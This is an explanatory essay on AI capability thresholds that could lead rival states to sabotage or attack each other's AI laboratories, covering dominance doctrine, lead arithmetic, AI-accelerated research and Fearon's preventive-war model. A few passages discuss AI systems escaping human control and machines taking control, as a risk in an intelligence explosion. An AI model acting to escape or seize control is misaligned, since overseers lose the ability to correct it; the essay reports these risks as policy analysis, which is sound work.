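# Capability thresholds that provoke escalation: human-level decision-making AI and the AGI milestone

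## What a capability threshold is and who reacts to it

A capability threshold is a level of artificial intelligence (AI) ability at which an actor has said it will change its behaviour, or at which others expect it to. AI companies set thresholds for themselves, such as a level of skill with bioweapons or cyberattacks that calls for stronger safeguards. In international security, the term also covers a level at which a government may believe a rival will have won, so that sabotage or war looks better than waiting. One candidate is AI that plans and decides about as well as a capable person.

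Suppose two rival blocs, A and B, are developing advanced AI. Bloc B's intelligence service reports that a laboratory in Bloc A is perhaps six months away from a system that can plan and decide like a skilled person, though nobody in Bloc B has seen the system run. Given a broad aim, it would work out the steps, assign the work and revise the plan when a step failed.

Bloc B's leaders can carry on with their own programme and hope that the report exaggerates. They can try to steal the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think theft could let a competitor keep catching up if it has the skill to run and improve what it steals, and they doubt that the major laboratories will soon be secure enough to prevent this. Bloc B's leaders can also turn to sabotage, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025),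 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe as ranging from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical damage to the data centre. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Or Bloc B can attack openly, which would mean one nuclear-armed state striking another if the blocs were the United States and China. Each move to a more severe form of conflict, from spying to sabotage or from sabotage to military strikes, is an escalation.

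Bloc B's leaders will act on what they believe about the laboratory, and they may be wrong. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that powerful AI may never give the United States the dominance that some predict, but the risk of extreme preventive action may rise anyway if its adversaries perceive a severe enough threat. Leaders can also underestimate the threat. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers with no experience of superintelligent AI are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which would make an attack less likely.

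### The main terms

Human-level decision-making AI means AI that chooses and pursues courses of action in open-ended situations about as well as a capable person. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a broader term for AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Superintelligence far exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. A system could plausibly run a company well and still fail at some tasks that most people find easy, so a rival who fears machine decision-making might become alarmed before anyone agrees that AGI exists.

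A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. Writers disagree about how long such a lead must last. Patell and Guest adopt a definition that requires the holder to keep its lead indefinitely. That condition matters to Bloc B because a rival that expects to catch up in a few years has less reason to risk war than one that expects to be dominated permanently.

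Research on AI races usually attributes the decisive advantage to superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) therefore distinguishes AGI from superintelligence. It argues that a state might gain from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, and that other states could probably keep rough military parity by doing the same. If so, rivals fear AGI mainly as a step toward superintelligence, since a system that can direct AI research might quickly produce its own successors.

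An attack by Bloc B on Bloc A's laboratory would be preventive. Under the definitions the Royal Australian Air Force uses, a preventive strike aims to stop an adversary from acquiring the capability to attack, while a pre-emptive strike responds to an obvious threat of attack. Bloc A has not prepared an attack and may never intend one. Bloc B would be acting on forecasts of what the unfinished system will be able to do and how Bloc A will use it. If Bloc B instead saw Bloc A readying missiles and fired first, the strike would be pre-emptive. Hendrycks and colleagues give two nuclear-age precedents for preventive thinking. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but neither attack took place.

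### Why decision-making and not translation

When AI translates text or recalls information, people still direct the work by choosing the document and deciding what to do with the result. However good the translation becomes, an army or a company still needs about as many people who can run it as before.

An AI that sets its own intermediate goals could replace some research directors, managers and staff officers. Asked to halve the cost of a battery, it would have to choose which chemistries to test, divide the laboratory's time among them, and drop the favourite if it was failing. Organisations employ people to make choices like these, but such people are scarce and take decades to train, whereas software is cheap to copy. Hendrycks and colleagues describe capable AI agents as a way of turning capital into labour, so that a country's power would depend on how good its AI systems are and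 how many chips it has to run them.

The ability to direct research causes the most alarm because AI systems could apply it to AI research. AI R&D automation is the share or speed of AI research and development that AI systems carry out themselves. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who expect AI to bring dominance commonly believe that whoever automates this work first, even with a small lead, will move permanently ahead.

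The word "open-ended" in the definition excludes many systems that outperform humans at a fixed task. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman performance at the board game Go, makes better decisions than any person, but only within a game whose board, rules and aim are fixed in advance. If the threshold were simply "AI that decides better than humans", AlphaGo would have met it years ago.

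### The three parts of a threshold

A usable threshold needs a definition, a way to tell when a system meets it, and a response. Suppose Bloc B announces that it will disable the data centre running any AI system in Bloc A that directs a research programme for three months without human managers, and both blocs agree on inspectors who can check who is managing the work. This threshold would have all three parts, whether or not the policy is a good one.

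Now suppose Bloc B warns only against "human-level AI". The laboratory in Bloc A builds a system that plans its own experiments but needs a manager's signature every week. Ministers in Bloc A believe the system is well short of human level, but analysts in Bloc B believe it has already passed it. Bloc B responds with sabotage, which looks to Bloc A like an unprovoked attack.

If the threshold is worded exactly but there are no inspectors, Bloc B has to guess whether a system has crossed it from chip purchases, intercepted messages and the company's own boasts. It could wreck a harmless commercial product or miss the system it was worried about.

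In the last failure, both sides agree on the threshold's wording and know that the system has met it, but Bloc B never decided what it would do. Its cabinet either improvises in a crisis or does nothing. If it does nothing, Bloc A learns to ignore the next warning.

Existing proposals are weak on these points. Hendrycks and colleagues sort the problems of AI security into tame technical tasks and "wicked problems", which are open-ended and can get new difficulties from each attempted solution. Under deterrence, they count preparing cyberattacks on data centres as tame. They count defining escalation thresholds, signalling intent, watching rival projects and keeping verification up to date as wicked, which implies that building the means of attack is easier than knowing when to use it.

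Researchers have not settled on a definition of a capability threshold. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open research questions what a decisive strategic advantage would look like and what level of intelligence it would take. There may be no such level. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe advocates of racing as picturing a series of capability levels, one of which gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone on the level below. If progress is more continuous than that, no single step confers the advantage, and someone has to choose where to set the threshold. Governments can still act on a chosen threshold, as they do with speed limits, but rivals will find it harder to agree where it lies.

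### AI as a cause of fear and AI as an adviser

The subject here is people who escalate because of what a rival's AI can do. A different danger, easily confused with this one, is that AI systems could escalate a crisis through the advice they give commanders or the actions they take for them.

Rendall and colleagues discuss both. They warn about AI as an adviser that military automation shortens the time for decisions, that leaders may rely too heavily on AI advice, and that a state might delegate nuclear launch decisions to a machine, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. These risks don't depend on either side being ahead. A mediocre AI adviser could worsen a quarrel over fishing rights between two states that have no frontier laboratories. Bloc B's ministers, on the other hand, could order an attack on Bloc A's data centre without any advice from AI.

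Evidence about one threshold does not necessarily apply to the other. An experiment in which a language model recommends a missile strike is useful for studying machine advice, but it is little help in predicting whether a government would go to war over a laboratory. The dangers do have a common source, since Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to encourage both automated nuclear decision-making and fear of a shifting balance of power.

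### Where the idea came from

The idea was first about machines and humanity, and later also about rival states. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. The British mathematician Irving John Good then described how this could happen. Good (1962) imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. He predicted an "explosive development in science" at that stage.

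Good published his best-known version three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving their successors. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints the central passage.

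In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of its competitors to dictate the future. Katja Grace (2014) summarises the chapter on this question in *Superintelligence 7*. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whether a project could gain one depends on its lead over the rest. Leading projects in his historical examples were ahead by a few months to a few years, which might be enough in an intelligence explosion. He also noted that states expecting such an explosion might want to monitor the projects involved or take them over. The researcher Paul Christiano argued, in a dissent published with Grace's summary, that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget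 would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

By 2024 the argument had reached Washington. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. In November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China, published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first of its 32 recommendations asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX Rating", which gives a project priority for industrial supplies. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

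The recommendation covers the three parts unevenly. Its response is to race. Its definition combines two different levels, describing systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Matching people in general is a much lower bar than beating the best of them at everything. The recommendation includes no test that Congress or Beijing could use to tell whether the programme had succeeded.

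### Who reacts

The two governments that matter most are those of the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's declaration, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But Amadori and colleagues cite the chief executive of Alibaba, a large Chinese company, describing AGI as the firm's primary objective.

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, are likely to reach a threshold first. Several have said they aim to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written about moving beyond AGI to superintelligence, and Meta has set up a laboratory to pursue it.

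A foreign government may not treat these firms as private. Patell and Guest point to Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, and add that adversaries might assume close ties to the government even where few exist. They cite Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers consistently connected Google DeepMind's capabilities, as displayed in AlphaGo, with American state power. A company that announces a breakthrough to impress investors may therefore signal to a foreign defence ministry that the United States has crossed a capability threshold.

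That ministry's reaction will depend partly on how it expects advanced AI to change the world. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. The dominance doctrine holds that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else, which gives a rival a motive to strike early. Believers in the extinction doctrine expect people to lose control of superintelligence, so they would fear a rival's success even if that rival meant no harm. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over much human work without overturning the military balance, so a government that accepts it has little reason to attack a data centre.

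## Why human-level decision-making might give one side a decisive advantage

The dominance doctrine depends on a chain of six claims:

1. An AI system can direct research about as well as a capable person.
2. Its owner can run many copies of it at once.
3. The copies speed up progress in AI.
4. Faster progress turns a short lead into a large gap in ability.
5. The owner can turn that gap into military power.
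6. That power can defeat a nuclear deterrent.

All six claims have to hold for the conclusion to follow. If each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is about 53% likely, and at 70% each it is about 12% likely. The early claims are easier to check than the later ones, because companies can measure how much AI speeds up their own research, but nobody can run a realistic test of whether a new weapon would disarm a nuclear power.

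### Why directing research matters

Suppose an AI project spends four-fifths of its time on code and experiments and the other fifth on deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times faster, the whole project goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI makes them instantaneous, the project goes only five times faster, because the decisions take as long as before. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. An AI that makes these decisions as well as the research director, but faster, could remove the limit.

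Copying adds to the effect, since a laboratory whose AI does the director's job can run as many copies as its chips allow. Rendall and colleagues note that AI systems able to copy themselves could come to far outnumber people. But the copies would compete for chips with the experiments they order, and if the remaining chips can test only ten ideas, a thousand directors may be little better than ten. According to the doctrine Amadori and colleagues describe, AI could ease a shortage of chips too, perhaps by speeding up their design and production. That would probably take longer than improving software because it requires building factories.

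Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how strong the feedback is. In a simple model, each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement r times as large. If r is 0.5, a first gain of 10% leads to further gains of 5%, 2.5% and so on, with the total approaching 20%. If r is above 1, each gain is larger than the last, which is the intelligence explosion that Good described.

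### How much AI now speeds up AI research

Anthropic has reported that its AI model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, and people still supervised the work that Claude led, so 26% is not the share of research that AI carries out alone.

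If the 26% figure is a share of working time, cutting that time to zero would make the work as a whole about 1.35 times faster. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. But Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration in September. Cunningham and colleagues judged that same month that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, which means that r is below 1 in the simple model.

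A newer estimate comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that Anthropic invited to review its internal data and interview its staff. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and saw results from unreleased models. Using Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, METR estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Growth in computing capacity did not explain the speedup. METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research and development, but was very unsure of that share.

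METR found that Anthropic's researchers mainly use the models as assistants. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that METR thinks AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could by default accelerate further. In informal polls on the company's Slack, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. This is compatible with the much lower figure for the company as a whole, because someone who does half of a job 12 times faster and the other half at the old speed finishes the whole job only about 1.8 times faster.

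The estimate could be wrong in either direction. METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. The measure could also understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. Even so, this is fairly good evidence that AI speeds up AI research. There is much less evidence that AI can direct the research, since most of the speed-up seems to come from people working with AI assistants.

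### The arithmetic of a lead

If capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader's capability is 2^(lead time / doubling time) times its rival's. A bloc six months ahead has a 1.4-fold advantage if capability doubles every 12 months, and a 64-fold advantage if it doubles every month.

| Doubling time | Three-month lead | Six-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold | 2-fold |
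| 4 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 1 month | 8-fold | 64-fold | 4,096-fold |

Suppose Bloc A's AI becomes able to direct research, and the bloc's capability starts doubling every month instead of every 12 months. Bloc B is six months behind and continues at the old pace. By the time Bloc B reaches the same level, Bloc A has doubled its capability six times and is 64-fold ahead. Bloc B then speeds up to the same rate, so the gap stays at 64-fold. Bloc A's lead is still six months, but capability now doubles in each of those months.

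Bloc A's advantage also depends on how long the fast period lasts. If the monthly doublings stop after three months in each bloc, perhaps because the easy improvements run out, the advantage peaks at about 9.5-fold. It falls back to 1.4-fold, roughly where it started, once Bloc B has had its own three fast months. Bloc A would have a few months to use its advantage. Believers in the dominance doctrine make a stronger prediction, that the gap will keep growing. That would require the doubling time to keep shrinking, or Bloc A to stop Bloc B from catching up.

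In a passage of *Situational Awareness* that Amadori and colleagues quote, Aschenbrenner calls it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive "if there is a rapid intelligence explosion", because a few months could then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Progress is now far slower than that. If capability used to double every 12 months, the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR estimates would mean that a six-month lead produces a capability gap of about 1.9-fold, up from 1.4-fold. Doubling every month would require a twelvefold acceleration from that baseline.

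He also suggested that the United States could use part of its lead to work on safety, as Rendall and colleagues describe. A government might refuse when the time came, because a pause could give up much of its advantage. With a doubling every month, giving up three months of a six-month lead cuts a 64-fold advantage to 8-fold. With a doubling every 12 months, the same pause cuts it only from 1.4-fold to 1.2-fold.

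None of these ratios measures military power. "Capability" has no agreed unit, and a system that handles tasks twice as long may be much more or much less than twice as useful to an army. If the unit is research output, a 64-fold advantage means Bloc B needs more than five years to do what Bloc A does in a month. Bloc A would then have many new designs, but no more ships, missiles or trained crews than before.

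### How a rival could close the gap

If AI progress is fairly continuous, one side would need a lead of many capability levels to dominate the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of an owner of a level 30 AI, who might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one just behind. If each level doubled capability, a 15-level lead would mean about 33,000 times the rival's capability. A bloc whose capability doubled every month would have to be 15 months ahead to have that lead.

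Leads of that size may be hard to build. Brundage and Werner (2025), cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, point to diminishing returns from adding computing power and data. The leader therefore has to work harder for each advance than a follower does to copy it. A follower can also train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, a technique called distillation. However, AI might keep finding more efficient ways to train AI, and those gains may not diminish as quickly.

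Theft is a quicker way to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five cybersecurity levels, the highest of which can withstand top-priority operations by well-resourced states. AI companies are generally at level two or three, and quick fixes are very unlikely to get them to level four or five within a few months. If Bloc B steals a model one month after Bloc A finishes it, and can use it for research as well as Bloc A can, a 64-fold gap shrinks to 2-fold. But AI may also help companies secure their systems, and stealing a model's weights doesn't give Bloc B more chips. With a tenth of Bloc A's chips, Bloc B could run only about a tenth as many copies.

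Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can reply that Bloc A would be dominant before Bloc B had time to steal or copy anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant the explosion for the sake of argument, but answer that an explosion would also make Bloc A more likely to lose control of its systems. A person, company or state has a decisive strategic advantage only if it still controls the leading AI. This is a good argument against racing, but it would hardly reassure Bloc B, which has as much to fear from an uncontrolled superintelligence as anyone else.

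### From research to weapons

Hendrycks and colleagues regard superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation. Ding and Dafoe (2023) are more sceptical because of the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, which have uses across the whole economy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Ding and Dafoe think military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Robotics has advanced slowly compared with AI software, so an AI might design a superb drone long before anyone could build it in large numbers.

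In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon illustrates the delay with a hypothetical AI that has a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work. People still have to set up factories and production processes, and the armed forces then have to learn to use the swarms. Each stage involves thousands of small decisions by people who want different things and don't tell each other all they know. Fearon concludes that the largest military benefit may go to the country that reorganises its arms industry best, which probably depends more on its government and society than on its AI.

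Believers in dominance expect AI to shorten these delays too. The capabilities that Amadori and colleagues list include the automation of key industries, followed by an explosion in production. A human-level decision-making AI that can run a laboratory could perhaps also run a factory or a procurement office. It would help less where the delay comes from conflicting interests, such as two services fighting over one budget. A dictator could override such disputes more easily than an elected government could, so the delay may differ between rivals.

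Cyberweapons are an exception to much of this because they need no factories. Fearon accepts that if one side could remove every intrusion from its own networks while disabling the enemy's command, communications and surveillance, its conventional forces would have a large advantage in the short run. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. He thinks that if both sides had advanced AI, each would be less confident in complex operations because its networks might contain hidden intrusions, and this might discourage attacks.

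### Subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly

A military advantage is decisive in the full sense only if it overcomes rivals' nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. Under "subnuclear dominance", a state can project power widely and subdue adversaries, but their nuclear deterrents remain intact. Ways to achieve this include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, advanced drones, and exotic devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse. Under a "strategic monopoly", the state also overturns the nuclear balance and can do as it likes with its rivals.

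A strategic monopoly would require different weapons. Sensors might make the ocean "transparent", exposing missile submarines. AI might locate every mobile missile launcher, or run a missile defence that stopped any missiles that survived a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues also allow for weapons that nobody can yet foresee. Aschenbrenner was confident that superintelligence would bring such a monopoly. In another passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he says the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", and he imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

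A state could gain a lot from subnuclear dominance alone. Fearon notes that early and skilful use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and that the first users of AI-driven weapons might likewise seize or hold contested territory. China, for example, might use better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Such gains could have serious consequences for the countries involved even if they gave no state control of a nuclear-armed rival.

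### Whether a nuclear deterrent would survive

Fearon's essay, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", argues that a strategic monopoly is very unlikely. He uses "AGI" for anything from today's models to superintelligence, so that the argument covers all of them. He takes the nuclear revolution to mean that a state can now destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, and that the enemy cannot reliably prevent this.

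Fearon's main example is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of that of the United States, and its economy is tiny compared with either. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Now it is fairly safe from invasion, and the United States has not been able to stop its weapons programme despite having thousands more warheads. If a conventional and economic advantage that large can't subdue North Korea, Fearon sees little reason to think that an economy enriched by AI could subdue China or the United States.

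He compares past wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A serious dispute between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more about the outcome, and a government fighting for its survival cares a great deal.

An AI-equipped state could escape this situation only with a first strike that disarms its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. The strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. If a hypothetical strike needed 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9% chance of working, the whole plan would have about a 37% chance of working. A good planner would build in backups,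 but one surviving submarine might still be able to destroy several cities.

The defender can also make the problem harder. Fearon suggests using more decoys, separating nuclear command systems more strictly from outside networks, and making random choices that no intelligence could predict. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, they could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy anti-submarine forces couldn't reach them. A cyberattack on command systems might work for a time, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered.

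An enemy could counter a missile shield with missiles that change course unpredictably, or with weapons other than missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered autonomous torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. Fearon adds that a state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

Most of these measures take time, so the speed of progress matters again. Submarines at sea already protect some arsenals, but a state that had to build new weapons or hide old ones might need years. If Bloc A went from human-level AI to a working first-strike plan in six months, Bloc B might not be ready. Fearon would answer that Bloc A also needs time to build sensors and missiles, and that its leaders still couldn't be confident in an untested plan. This step seems to me the hardest part of the argument to defend, because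 an attacker needs to be nearly certain of success, while the defender needs only a reasonable chance of hitting back.

Fearon's critics can say that a superintelligence might do things no person has thought of. He compares arguing on those terms to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI can have any power consistent with physics, including brainwashing an enemy's generals, then no defence is adequate and there is little left to discuss. Racing to get such a power first would make no sense, since nobody could safely trust their own leaders with it. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence could not do, such as predict a private coin toss.

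Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. They make this point about AI that escapes human control, but it also applies to new weapons. They suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. The objection is a good reason not to put the probability at zero, but it gives no reason to think the probability is high, and it does not rebut Fearon's particular arguments about untested plans and cheap countermeasures.

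Their other reply is that leaders' fears of a disarming strike, even if unjustified, could make a state quick to fire in a crisis. Fearon largely agrees. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely but sees more danger in a tense crisis where each side fears that the other is about to shoot. He also expects states that doubt their deterrents to start costly and dangerous arms races. A government could therefore have reason to fear a rival's AI laboratory even if the AI there could never locate submarines.

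## When a rival would rather attack than wait

Suppose Bloc B's leaders believe that Bloc A will be much stronger next year. A war would badly damage both blocs, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. Bloc A could offer trade, territory or a share in the benefits of its AI, and promise to keep to the terms later. But once it is stronger, it can get better terms by threatening war, and no court or police force can hold it to its promise. A rising state therefore cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

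*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that this problem can cause a war between states that agree on who is stronger, understand each other's aims and would both like to avoid fighting. The declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect the other state to attack it.

Fearon's main example is 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Austrian leaders thought this might break up their empire. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise, so it was hardly worth proposing. Fearon thinks the fear of a stronger Russia made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but he doesn't think it caused the First World War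 by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

### The condition for preventive war

In Fearon's model, two states divide a good in every period. The good might be control of a disputed region, and a period might be a year. Bloc A, the rising state, demands a share each year, and Bloc B either accepts or fights. The winner of a war keeps the whole good forever.

Bloc A's chance of winning a war is p₁ this year and p₂ from next year on. Both blocs value next year δ times as much as this year, where δ is between 0 and 1. If a year's control of the whole good counts as 1, controlling it for ever is worth 1/(1 − δ). War costs Bloc B a one-off amount c, counted in years' worth of the good. If Bloc B fights now, it can expect

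(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c

If Bloc B waits, Bloc A will leave it next year with only as much as it could get by fighting then. The most Bloc A can do to keep the peace is to let Bloc B have the whole good this year, so waiting is worth at most

1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c]

Bloc B attacks if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives the condition for preventive war:

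δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

With δ = 0.9 and c = 3, the right side is 0.03. If Bloc A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.95 in one year, the left side is 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.355, so Bloc B attacks. If Bloc A instead reaches 0.95 in nine yearly steps of 0.05, the left side is −0.005 at the first step and lower at each later one, so the peace holds even though Bloc A ends up just as strong.

These numbers need correcting because the formula puts Bloc A's demand after the leap at 1.25 times the whole good. Bloc A can take at most all of it, which leaves Bloc B with nothing. The table gives the corrected values in years' worth of the good.

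| Bloc A's chance of winning this year | Next year | Bloc B's value from attacking now | Most Bloc B can get by waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.95 (leap) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 2.35 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 1.45 |
| 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

From 0.70 on, Bloc B would gain nothing by fighting, so Bloc A can take the whole good without a war. Bloc B loses everything on both paths, but on the gradual path Bloc A has several years to offer it enough to make waiting worthwhile. Before a leap, Bloc A has only one year, and even giving Bloc B the whole good for that year isn't enough.

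Bloc A may be able to avoid an attack by limiting its own growth. Fearon points to the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make gains too, so that they had less reason to attack. The AI equivalent might be sharing a model or the chips to run it.

### How belief in a leap creates the motive

A bloc can start a war because it expects its rival to leap ahead, even if the leap never comes. Suppose Bloc B's leaders think there is a probability q that Bloc A's chance of winning will jump to 0.95 next year, and that otherwise it will stay at 0.5 for good. Attacking is still worth 2, and waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (1 − q) × 2. Bloc B therefore attacks if its leaders put q above about 44%, even if Bloc A's engineers know that no leap is coming.

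This is why it matters whether governments treat human-level decision-making as a point after which a rival has lost. A government that expects AI to improve a little each year is on the gradual path in the table. If it becomes convinced that one particular system will decide the outcome of the rivalry, it moves to the top row, even if the technology has not changed.

Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power also explain two other commitment problems that Fearon had described. One arises when striking first gives either side a big advantage, and the other when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. As an example of the second, Stalin apparently thought some tiny Finnish islands were necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused to give them up in 1939, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more,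 and the Winter War followed.

China and the United States could come into conflict over advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues note that Taiwan makes a large share of them, and they expect an AI race to raise the chances that a crisis there ends in war. The two countries would find it hard to settle such a dispute by dividing the supply of chips, since each side's share would affect how much it could demand in later negotiations.

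### What the model leaves out

The winner of a war in Fearon's model keeps the good for ever, but an attack on a data centre might fail or only delay the rival. Suppose Bloc B has half the good and expects to lose it all from next year. An attack that permanently prevented this loss would be worth 4.5 years' control of the whole good, before subtracting what Bloc B would lose by attacking. An attack that delayed the loss by two years would be worth about 0.86 years' control. If that attack had an even chance of working, its expected value would be about 0.43.

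Bloc B has to weigh the expected gain from attacking against the risk of retaliation. If a nuclear war would deprive it of 100 years' worth of the good, a 1% chance of war is an expected loss of one year's worth, more than twice the expected gain. Bloc B would do better to wait, even though it expects to lose everything it has. Attacking could become the better choice if the good in dispute were the survival of its government, because the damage from a war would then be smaller relative to what Bloc B stood to lose by waiting.

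An attack probably would not work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China can hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks would succeed. The delay caused by a successful attack would depend on the target. Engineers can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy, but a destroyed chip factory takes years to replace.

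Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that seems harmless. Training a model, unlike massing troops on a border, threatens nobody directly. But they think a government might risk war to keep its rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

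Bloc B may also doubt that the threshold is real. Even if it knew everything about Bloc A's system, it might not know whether human-level decision-making leads to military dominance or just to better-run companies. This doubt weakens the motive to attack, since it lowers q in the example above. It also gives Bloc B a reason to wait for proof. But if crossing the threshold does produce a leap, proof may come only when an attack can no longer succeed.

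Fearon's other explanation for war is that states have private information, such as how strong their militaries are, and reasons to mislead each other about it. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan and refused to make real concessions. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. The Japanese couldn't correct the Russians' mistake by describing the quality of their forces, because the Russians had no reason to believe them. Revealing the war plan might have ruined it.

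AI laboratories are in a similar position. Evidence detailed enough to convince a rival that a system is harmless might also help the rival copy it. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

### How likely an attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025) combine several of these considerations in one framework in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a study for RAND, an American policy institute. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, quotes their four variables from a version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

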